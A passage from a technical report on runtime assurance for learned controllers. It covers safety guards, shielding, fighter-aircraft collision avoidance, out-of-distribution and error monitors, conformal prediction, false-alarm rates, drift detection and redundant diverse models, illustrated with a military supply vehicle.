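If the network regained control as soon as the distance rose above 62 m, it might repeatedly accelerate and trigger the brake a second later. Designers can prevent this by returning control only after the distance has stayed above a larger margin for some time, or after a person has inspected the vehicle.

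The safety argument for such a vehicle does not depend on the quality of the network. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as the main attraction of guarded designs, which can give strong assurance for a whole system while assuming little about its AI. But the monitor, the switch and the fallback must keep working when the network fails. If they all share a computer with the network and the network's software crashes it, the fallback cannot brake the vehicle.

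### Letting the controller choose only safe actions

Shielding is a related method that restricts the learned controller's choices instead of taking over from it. Before each decision, a program works out which actions would leave the vehicle able to stop, and the controller may choose only among those.

Suppose the vehicle is driving at 20 m/s, an obstacle is 72 m ahead, and the controller chooses an action every half second. With the same braking figures as before, the program would calculate:

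| Action for the next half second | Distance left afterwards | Distance then needed to stop | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 61.8 m | 65.6 m | No |
| Hold speed | 62.0 m | 60.0 m | Yes |
| Brake gently at 2 m/s² | 62.3 m | 54.6 m | Yes |

Full braking is always allowed. If the controller holds its speed, half a second later either holding speed or braking gently would leave too little room, so only full braking would be allowed.

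A controller with a shield can usually slow down smoothly, whereas a Simplex switch would let it carry on and then brake hard. A shield can also operate during training, so that a controller can learn by trial and error without hitting anything. But the designers need a model of what every action will do, and their proof that an action is safe holds only if the model is right. Such a model is easy to build for one vehicle and one stationary obstacle, but very hard to build for a dozen pedestrians who can each change direction.

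### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter aircraft provide the best field evidence for runtime assurance, although the monitor overrides a human pilot. Pilots can black out in tight turns or lose track of which way is up, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people, according to Fabara (2012).

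According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) relies on satellite positioning and a stored terrain database. It predicts the aircraft's path, and if a crash is imminent, it levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems only gave a warning, which an unconscious pilot could not act on.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, report that the designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way and avoid collisions. The order makes sense because pilots can switch off a system that gets in their way. For example, a system that can prevent 98 percent of crashes will prevent only 49 percent if pilots have switched it off in half of the dangerous situations.

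The designers therefore had to find out how late a recovery must start for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. Auto GCAS has to act after that moment but while a full-strength pull-up can still clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The researchers also warned that a pilot who trusts it too much might fly more aggressively.

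Pilots wanted to be able to override the system at any moment, and the test team at first allowed it. But one tester, quoted by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, said that a 0.3-second override could mean losing hundreds of feet of altitude. The team concluded that a complete override would leave pilots less protected. A backup controller with very little time to act therefore cannot share control with the operator it has just replaced.

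The designers of Auto GCAS wanted a system that could have prevented up to 98 percent of past crashes, and Lyons and colleagues report that test pilots found it highly reliable in operational testing. But testers choose which dives to fly and are unlikely to choose one that nobody could survive, so the system may do better in tests than in service.

The system entered service in 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of its developers, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a visit to the engineers by a pilot saved by the system, a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness in a turn. Lockheed Martin was still giving the same totals in December 2026, when it announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения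 столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy will also install it, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

Twelve saves is a good record, but calculating a success rate would require a count of the aircraft that hit the ground with the system switched on. The tally leaves out false activations too. Treating every save as a death prevented is also questionable, because the 34 earlier accidents caused only 24 deaths. This objection is weaker for pilots who had blacked out, since they could not have ejected.

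False activations have been measured better for a version that NASA designed for light aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested it for the US aviation regulator in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*. In more than 60,000 simulated situations, it prevented 98.5 percent of crashes. When run on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have taken control unnecessarily on over 30 percent of them. That is about one unneeded takeover every 75 minutes in the air. Many would have happened near airports, for instance when a pilot touched down and took off again or practised an emergency landing. Errors in the recorded altitude caused some of the others, so the real rate may be lower. Even so, few private pilots would leave such a system switched on, and Hook and colleagues concluded that it needed further tuning.

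A light aircraft is probably a harder case because it climbs slowly and so must start its recovery earlier. The F-16's Auto GCAS has advantages that an AI system in traffic would lack: the terrain is fixed and mapped, the physics of a pull-up is well understood, and more height is nearly always safer. Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a conventional monitor can rescue an aircraft from a dangerous controller, but not that AI is safe.

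### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have used runtime assurance with real AI controllers in the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the aircraft's "safety trips", which engineers had already proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Air Force test pilot school's chief test pilot, found this disconcerting because for a moment things still seem to be getting worse.

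The same parts appear in each of the systems described so far:

| Part | Supply vehicle | F-16 with Auto GCAS | X-62A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | Neural network | Human pilot | AI agent |
| What the monitor checks | Distance to solid objects | Predicted path against a terrain map | More than 200 flight limits |
| Fallback | Full braking | Wings-level pull-up at 5 g | Automatic steadying, then the safety pilot |
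| Who drives or flies next | The network, after a wait or an inspection | The same pilot | The safety pilot |

The AI agents learned air combat through billions of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They first flew the X-62A in late 2022, and in September 2023 it fought a mock dogfight against a human pilot in another F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base, which hosted the tests. The X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024). The result of the first dogfights is classified.

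The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, and sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day. It left the safety trips unchanged, so the evidence for them still applied to each new version of the AI. The team could not have tested this quickly if it had needed to start collecting evidence again after every update. This is an advantage of runtime assurance for a military that wants to update its models every few weeks.

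The flights provide much less evidence about the AI itself. By the $3/p$ rule, 21 flights without an accident show only that fewer than about one flight in seven would end in one, and safety pilots were on board to help. The number of times the safety trips disconnected the AI would be more informative, but it cannot be inferred from DARPA's statement about safe flight. If the trips never disconnected it, the agents were probably flying well within the limits, whereas fifty disconnections would mean that the flights' safety depended heavily on the trips.

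More recent tests have given the AI harder tasks. Ryan (2026) reports in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that in April 2026 an agent in the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft 27 times in eight flights. That month the test pilot school also tried out new safety rules meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. Kohler's Air Force announcement of these tests, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no results for the rules. DARPA and the Air Force are also flying other F-16s with an autonomy kit while a human supervises (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*).

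### When a backup does not help

Some systems have no safe state to fall back to. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop as the supply vehicle can, and even a vehicle that stops in an ambush endangers its cargo and everyone behind it. The right response depends on the situation, and judging that may require the perception that has just failed. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 was pulling over, which its designers had intended as the safe response to a collision.

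Adelard doubts that many AI systems will have a conventional backup that can do the same job, because a developer who had one would normally use it instead of the AI. Control will therefore usually pass to a person, who may not be ready for it.

A monitor also cannot prevent a hazard that it does not sense. A terrain map doesn't show other aircraft, so the US Air Force developed a separate system to prevent collisions in the air. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, describes work to combine the two systems. They need to be combined because one might command a climb while the other commands a descent. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their templates for safety arguments, ask developers to justify the combination of guards as well as each guard.

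The supply vehicle's rangefinder has a similar weakness. It may miss a ditch, and it cannot distinguish a child from a cardboard box. A guard that can distinguish them probably needs a learned component of its own. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest stacking guards, with simpler ones monitoring more complex ones until the last is entirely conventional. The last guard here would still be the rangefinder, which would add protection against hitting people but not against driving into a ditch that the learned guard had missed.

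Multi-step plans are harder to safeguard than single commands. For example, an AI agent running a cooling plant might shut down one pump for maintenance, then an hour later send more water through the other to save energy. Each action is within its limits, but together they overload the only pump still running. A temperature monitor will raise the alarm only once the plant is heating up, which may be too late for the fallback. Adelard thinks it is unlikely that anyone can list all the action sequences open to a fully autonomous system, let alone work out which are safe. It would restrict such systems to uses that don't affect safety, or to settings where outside constraints limit what they can do, as when a robot works in an enclosed space.

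The outlook is better if a conventional program can check a finished plan before anyone carries it out, for example by running it on a detailed simulation of the plant. The AI can then be useful even if most of its plans are bad, as long as the check reliably rejects them.

Finally, the monitor's calculations may rest on a wrong physical model. Suppose the supply vehicle is on wet gravel after rain, and its brakes now achieve only 2 m/s². The vehicle needs 110 m to stop from 20 m/s, but the monitor still switches to the backup controller at 62 m. Every part works as its designers specified, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. The designers could set the switching distance at 110 m in all weather, but then the vehicle would brake on dry roads for objects that it could easily have avoided. They could instead add a sensor to measure the road's grip, but that sensor could also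 fail.

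## Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs and low confidence

A rangefinder can stop the supply vehicle in front of a solid object, but it cannot detect that the neural network has labelled a kneeling soldier as a crate. Engineers have therefore built monitors that check the network itself and trigger the fallback when its output seems doubtful. A good monitor would help with novel events that nobody listed in advance, the hazard for which the naval team found the least to rely on.

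### From a score to an alarm

These monitors compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. The score can come from the input (its brightness, for instance), from the network's internal activity or from its output. To set the threshold, engineers run the monitor on several thousand familiar images that they kept out of training and choose a value that 95 percent of the scores stay within. In use, an image that scores beyond the threshold raises an alarm, and the vehicle slows down, stops or calls a person.

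This procedure sets the false alarm rate at about 5 percent while conditions stay familiar, but engineers can learn the missed detection rate only by testing the monitor on inputs that the network gets wrong.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. The last layer of a classifier produces a number $z_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to one:

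$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad s(x)=\max_k p_k$$

Suppose the classes are person, crate and bush. If the last layer produces 6, 1 and 0, the score is 0.99. If it produces 2, 1 and 0, the score is 0.67, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 raises an alarm. But the scores for the training classes must add up to one, so the network has no output for "none of these", and a deer might well score 0.99 as a person. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of every score that uses only the classifier's output.

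Other scores use the network's features, the list of numbers $e(x)$ that it computes just before the last layer. Engineers calculate the average features $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features normally vary. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$d(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

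The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to features that vary little. If two features are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a departure of 1 from the average in the first feature adds 1 to the score, and the same departure in the second adds 100.

A further option is to train $M$ networks separately and measure how much their outputs $f_m(x)$ differ from their average $\bar f(x)$:

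$$u(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2$$

If five networks give "person" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.11. If all five give 0.9, it is zero, even if they are all wrong. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that training several models also takes a lot of computation.

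Adelard warns against reading a confidence score of 0.99 as a 1 percent chance of error. It says such scores are rough approximations at best, and that engineers should not use them in reliability calculations.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Monitors can look for quite different kinds of trouble, which Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort into three groups:

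- Conditions outside the operational design domain, such as snow on a route approved only for dry weather. A conventional sensor can often detect these.
- Inputs unlike the training data, such as a soldier in a new camouflage pattern on a dry day.
- Wrong outputs, such as a missed soldier in ordinary uniform. The input may look entirely familiar.

Most research has focused on detecting unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that a network does well on data like its training data and badly on everything else. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should detect wrong outputs instead. One of their reasons is that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of test pictures in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, then 55, then 38, and there was no obvious step at which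 the pictures stopped being familiar. Networks also handle many unfamiliar inputs correctly, so some alarms stop the machine needlessly. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the errors that networks make on familiar ones.

Guérin and colleagues measured the last problem by simulating a perfect detector, using their knowledge of which test images were unfamiliar. They tested it on two types of network and 27 collections of unfamiliar images. The detector typically still missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors when the images showed entirely new classes of object, and it missed more when the images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker.

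The share of errors that a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs misses could be much higher in practice, because it depends on how often new things appear. If a network is wrong on 6 percent of familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar one, and only one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, the detector misses about six errors in seven.

The argument is hard to fault when applied to grading monitors. Guérin and colleagues also tested six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether the test counted unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs. The argument is less help in building a monitor, since developers can't collect the errors a network will make in situations nobody has imagined. Stopping can also be justified when conditions leave the design domain, even if the current output is right, because the vehicle hasn't been tested in those conditions and nobody knows how often the next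 output will be wrong.

### Three monitors on a landing system

Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network had to draw a box that closely matched the runway, and it failed to do so on 20 percent of the test images.

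The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted approach path with, for example, a roll of no more than 10 degrees. The input monitor measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and number of edges, and flagged extreme values. The output monitor recorded the range of values in the network's last layer during correct detections and flagged any values outside that range.

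The study gives its results as shares of all images. Recalculated as shares of the wrong and the correct outputs, they are:

| Monitor | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Error rate among images that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Input | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Output | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The domain and input monitors did hardly better than flagging images at random, which would flag equal shares of wrong and correct outputs. Together the three monitors removed almost half of the errors, but they also removed so many correct outputs that the remaining ones were only slightly more reliable than before. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors leave the system available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

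When the researchers corrupted the test images with extra brightness, blur, fog and noise, the input monitor caught far more than before. It flagged every image at the highest brightness, where the network was wrong 61 percent of the time. In the heaviest fog it flagged 95 percent of images, although the network was right on 71 percent of them. It was weak against one type of blur, catching only 16 percent of errors at the middle setting. The output monitor did worst under the strongest noise, where the network was wrong on 82 percent of images and the monitor flagged just 6 percent of those errors.

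These monitors were deliberately simple, and the study judged each image separately, although a landing aircraft receives a stream of them. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a more elaborate design, in which a network estimates its own error for each runway corner and a separate check tests whether the corners fit the runway's known shape. The estimates were slightly overconfident even on normal images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes another, which would discard an output if the network's internal activity lacked the features on which correct outputs depend. This would target cases where the image looks normal and the network is confident, but the output has no sound basis.

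### Training a monitor on the network's mistakes

Developers can follow Guérin's argument by training a monitor on examples of the network's errors so that it predicts new ones. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) does this for a network that detects people, the same task the supply vehicle faces. The monitor compares the network's internal activity with that of a large general-purpose vision model. If the two do not match, it rejects the image.

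On ordinary photographs, the network found 64.3 percent of the people. With the monitor set to a 5 percent false alarm rate, the network found 84.5 percent of the people in the images the monitor accepted. Three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs, set to the same false alarm rate, raised the figure only to about 65 percent. This is good evidence for Guérin's view, although the comparison favours the new monitor because it was trained on labelled errors and the other detectors were not.

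The gain shrank in unfamiliar conditions. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. Across six collections that also included cartoons, paintings and tattoos, it rose from 29.1 to 34.2 percent on average. A monitor that learns from known mistakes is evidently better at finding similar mistakes than new kinds. The percentages also exclude people in the rejected images, and the vehicle still needs a safe response for them. The monitor also runs a second large network, and Zimmermann and colleagues left measuring the resulting delay to future work.

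### Inputs that differ only slightly from the training data

If a network was trained on vehicles, a detector may easily flag a photograph of a textile pattern as unfamiliar. A new type of enemy vehicle, the naval team's example, is harder to detect as unfamiliar because it will share most of its features with the old types. Researchers call the new vehicle a "near" input and the textile pattern a "far" one.

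Shin and Kim (*Don't Replace, Complement*, 2026) tested 18 detectors on near and far unfamiliar images, using networks trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet. The usual measure is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one, so 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect. On one modern network, the maximum softmax probability scored 86 percent for far images and 74 percent for near ones. Shin and Kim's addition, which measures how unusual an image is along the features most typical of its predicted class, improved every detector on near images. With it, one of the better detectors reached 92 percent for far images and 81 percent for near ones.

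The combined detector still makes many mistakes at 81 percent. When the unfamiliar images were near and the threshold was set so that the detector classified 95 percent of one group correctly, either the familiar or the unfamiliar images, it misclassified 63 percent of the other. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a model trained on both pictures and text, reports a similar error rate of 61 percent on one collection of near images.

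Monitors may miss unfamiliar inputs because classifiers learn features that separate their training classes, and these may not separate those classes from anything new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar images with a probability of only 54 percent. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. On harder image collections, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which is not possible for a real monitor, and it still could not fully separate them. They conclude that larger models and ensembles do not remove the problem.

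A detector that works on one network may also fail on another. In Shin and Kim's tests, the Mahalanobis score reached 79 percent on near images with one network and 55 percent with another. Detector rankings don't carry over between kinds of image either. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) audited 17 kinds and found that the Mahalanobis score had the best average result but failed badly on ImageNet.

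Benchmarks can also contain errors. The same audit found that one supposedly far image was a copy of a picture from ImageNet. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a detector that did much worse than guessing because the "unfamiliar" class was in its training data, although a check of 24 standard pairs of collections suggests that this mistake is uncommon. Published scores are therefore a poor guide for the supply vehicle's developers, who would need to test with their own cameras and with objects the vehicle might meet.

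### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

None of the scores so far comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction adds one by replacing a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least, say, 90 percent of the time. It works with any trained network:

1. Engineers set aside $n$ labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image they compute a score $s_i$ that is high when the network did badly, such as one minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
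3. They choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$ and sort the scores. The threshold $q$ is the score in position $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new image, the system outputs every label whose score is no higher than $q$.

With 999 images and an error rate of 10 percent, $q$ is the 900th smallest score. If $q$ is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the network gives 0.5 to person, 0.4 to crate and 0.1 to bush, the set contains person and crate, and the vehicle should brake.

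Zouzou and colleagues used the same idea to enlarge the boxes that a network draws around runways. They measured how far the true edges of known runways lay outside the predicted box, then moved the edges of every new box outwards by a margin that would have covered nearly all of those cases. This method can't help when the network misses an object entirely, such as a kneeling soldier, because there is no box to enlarge.

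The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new image and the set-aside images were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds for shuffled photographs from one summer, but not when summer photographs are followed by a vehicle's camera feed in winter. The guarantee therefore does not hold under distribution shift, the hazard for which it is most needed.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) shows how unpredictable the effect of a shift can be. Lee trained models for eight prediction tasks on a company's supply-chain records from before February 2020, set the thresholds on records from the first months of the pandemic, and tested the models on later ones. The target was for 90 percent of the prediction sets to contain the right answer. The actual share fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77 on another, though all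 eight faced the same disruption. The worst failures were mostly in models that depended heavily on a single input. Methods that keep adjusting the threshold restored the overall share but made the sets much less informative.

Even without any shift, the guarantee holds only on average, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that it may not hold for each subgroup. If 1 percent of people are kneeling and the rest are standing, the sets could contain the right label for 91 percent of standing people and 10 percent of kneeling people and still meet a 90 percent target.

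The method also needs a lot of data to reach safety targets. The position $k$ cannot exceed $n$, so $n$ must be at least $1/\alpha-1$. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 labelled images, and one in a billion requires almost a billion. The need for so much data also makes testing infeasible for the strictest targets.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the supply vehicle's network makes one error in 1,000 images, and a monitor catches 90 percent of errors with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. That would be a very good monitor by the standards of the studies above. Out of 100,000 images:

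| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong outputs | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 correct outputs | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Fewer than 2 percent of the alarms are real. The vehicle collects ten images a second, so it reaches 100,000 images in less than three hours and raises a false alarm about every two seconds. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09 percent, less than a fiftieth of its current level. A more reliable network lowers the proportion of alarms that are real, just as the sepsis alarms were correct less often on the general ward.

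Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the vehicle reacts. This would cut false alarms to about one in 8,000 if they were independent, but images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so an odd shadow that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next two. At 20 m/s, the vehicle would also travel another 4 m before reacting.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the fallback. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of simulated robot arms at many points during a task. They then returned to each point and tested whether the robot did better by carrying on or by switching to a scripted recovery, in more than 128,000 reruns. In one setting, 14 of 66 failed attempts had at least one saved point from which the robot had a reasonable chance of success by carrying on. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also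 use the recovery, so an alarm was worth more when a useful fallback was available.

If the only response to an alarm was to stop and start again, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately lost more time to needless restarts than it saved once its false alarm rate exceeded 2.0 to 3.3 percent. A real monitor that the researchers had tuned to a 5 percent false alarm rate was worse than no monitor, although it might have scored well on ordinary measures of detection. This comparison includes delays and restarts but not injuries, so many more false alarms could be acceptable for a vehicle near people than for a robot stacking blocks.

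### Detecting drift over weeks and months

The monitors described so far check one input at a time. Drift detectors compare whole batches, such as this week's images with the training images, and alert engineers that conditions are changing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, distinguishes several kinds of drift. In data drift the inputs change, for example because a camera lens slowly clouds over. In concept drift the right answer changes for the same input, as when shelling makes a route planner's usual bridge unsafe. In label drift the mix of outputs changes, perhaps because a vehicle meets many more pedestrians.

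Engineers can't track the error rate directly because nobody labels the images as they come in. Naveed and colleagues note that developers use drift in the inputs and outputs as a substitute. Drift can mislead in both directions. The images may change a lot without affecting accuracy, or they may hardly change on average while the few kneeling soldiers among them become twice as common.

In Lee's eight supply-chain tasks, standard drift tests raised the alarm every time, but the amount of drift they measured was almost unrelated to how badly each model failed. Engineers could not have used them to decide which models to switch off. Lee's alternative, checking beforehand how far a model depends on its most important input, predicted the damage much better for one family of decision-tree models, but it raised two false alarms among the eight tasks and worked poorly for neural networks.

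Developers can lessen the problem by training a model on a wider range of conditions. Adelard says this makes the model more resistant to drift but may reduce its accuracy in the most common conditions.

### How far to rely on these monitors

Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to catch out-of-distribution errors, mainly because such a monitor learns what is normal from the same data as the network. Its developers therefore face most of the same difficulties in showing that it works. If nobody photographed the base in fog, both the network and the monitor are untested in fog. Whatever disturbs the network may also disturb monitors that use its internal activity or confidence. The landing system's output monitor failed in this way when the images were noisy. Adelard recommends making the network itself more robust and working out in the hazard analysis what happens when an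 unfamiliar input gets through.

A monitor can still be worth having even if it misses a lot. Zimmermann and colleagues present theirs as an extra layer of safety, not a substitute for a good detector. In the calculation above, the monitor cuts undetected errors from 100 to 10 but raises about 55 false alarms for each real one. That is well worth it if each alarm only triggers a closer check by a second sensor, but not if it makes a convoy stop on a road under fire.

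Each position seems right for a different use. A developer who claims a tenfold reduction in risk has to show that the monitor still catches 90 percent of errors in the conditions that matter. In the landing study, one monitor caught 20 percent of errors on normal images and 6 percent on noisy ones. A developer whose safety argument already rests on a speed limit and a rangefinder can add the monitor without claiming a figure for it.

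Engineers can also use the alarms to choose which images to label when looking for errors, and this needs no fallback. In the example, 1.8 percent of the flagged images contain an error, compared with 0.1 percent of all images. Engineers who label 5,000 flagged images would find about 90 errors, while a random sample of the same size would contain about five.

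## Redundant and diverse models

A second model can supply a better output when the first model's output is doubtful, whereas a monitor can usually only flag the doubt. If the supply vehicle used two networks to detect people and braked whenever either detected one, it would fail to brake for someone only when both networks missed that person.

Engineers have long used redundancy to guard against random hardware failures. If a rangefinder fails in one hour out of 10,000, two that fail independently will both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if their readings differ, nobody can tell which one is faulty, so designers often fit three and use majority voting, which accepts the reading that at least two share.

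Copies of a program give no protection against the program's own mistakes. Three computers that run the same neural network on the same image will produce the same output, so if the network misses a kneeling soldier, a vote among them will not correct the error. Engineers therefore use different versions, hoping that these will make different mistakes.

### How often two models fail together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the joint failure rate from each model's own failure rate and the correlation $\rho$ between their failures. If both models have the same failure rate $p$, the formula is

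$$P(\text{both fail})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

The correlation between two models' failures is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same inputs. Two networks that each miss 1 percent of people will both miss 1 person in 10,000 if they fail independently. With a correlation of 0.3, they will both miss about 1 in 326, which is 31 times as many.

The formula also implies that the joint failure rate is at least $\rho p$. At a correlation of 0.3, adding a second network can reduce the number of people missed by a factor of at most 3.3, however good both networks are. To reach a joint failure rate of 1 in a billion, each network would need a failure rate of about 1 in 32,000 if the two were independent, but about 1 in 300 million at a correlation of 0.3.

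Adding more layers helps less when their failures are correlated. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten would fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10 percent of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards would add no protection.

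### Why separately written programs share mistakes

The doubts about independence come from research on conventional software. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs that students at two American universities had written separately to the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program.

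The programs were individually reliable. On average, each program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 130 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

On Knight and Leveson's figures, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million. That is 19 times fewer than a single program, though far more than the one in a million expected if the programs failed independently. People therefore go too far when they cite this experiment as proof that diversity doesn't work.

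A year earlier, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown mathematically why such shared failures are to be expected. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=p^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, the versions will fail together more often than by chance, even if their programmers worked separately.

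For example, suppose 3 percent of the supply vehicle's images of people show someone who is hard to see. Each network misses a third of those people, independently of the other, and finds everyone else. Each then misses 1 percent of people overall, but both miss the same person in 1 image out of 300. The correlation between their misses is about 0.33, and it comes entirely from the hard images.

With majority voting among three such networks, the vehicle would still miss 0.8 percent of people, because two networks that miss a person outvote one that detects them. If the vehicle braked whenever any of the three detected a person, it would miss only about 0.11 percent, but there would be more false alarms. If each network wrongly reports a person in one image out of 1,000, the vehicle could brake needlessly up to 108 times an hour, compared with 36 times for one network.

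### Ways to make models differ

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions developed by different methods. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be zero or negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Designers therefore need methods with different weaknesses.

| What differs | What it can protect against | What can still defeat both versions |
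|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | Quirks of one network design | Gaps and wrong labels in the shared training data |
| Training data | Gaps or poisoned images in one collection | Images that are ambiguous to any network |
| Sensor, such as a camera and a thermal camera | Darkness, glare or a dirty lens | A person hidden from both; errors in combining the readings |
| Method, such as a network and a conventional rangefinder program | Mistakes peculiar to learned components | Hazards that neither can detect, such as a shallow ditch |

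Combining different types of sensor looks like the best choice for the supply vehicle, because darkness hides a soldier from an ordinary camera but not from a thermal one. Both cameras can still fail at the same time. At noon in a desert, glare may blind the ordinary camera while the ground is as warm as the soldier's body, which hides the soldier from the thermal camera.

A vehicle also has to combine its sensors' findings correctly. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how its radar classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its lidar, a laser scanner, then switched between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown". Because the label kept changing, the software never worked out her path. Another sensor would probably not have saved her, because the car had already detected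 her.

Diversity also doesn't help when the fault is in a part that both systems share. Some proposed self-driving systems have a separate safety program that checks every planned manoeuvre, but it uses the same map of nearby objects as the main system. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the safety program can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from that map.

### Correlated errors in vision models

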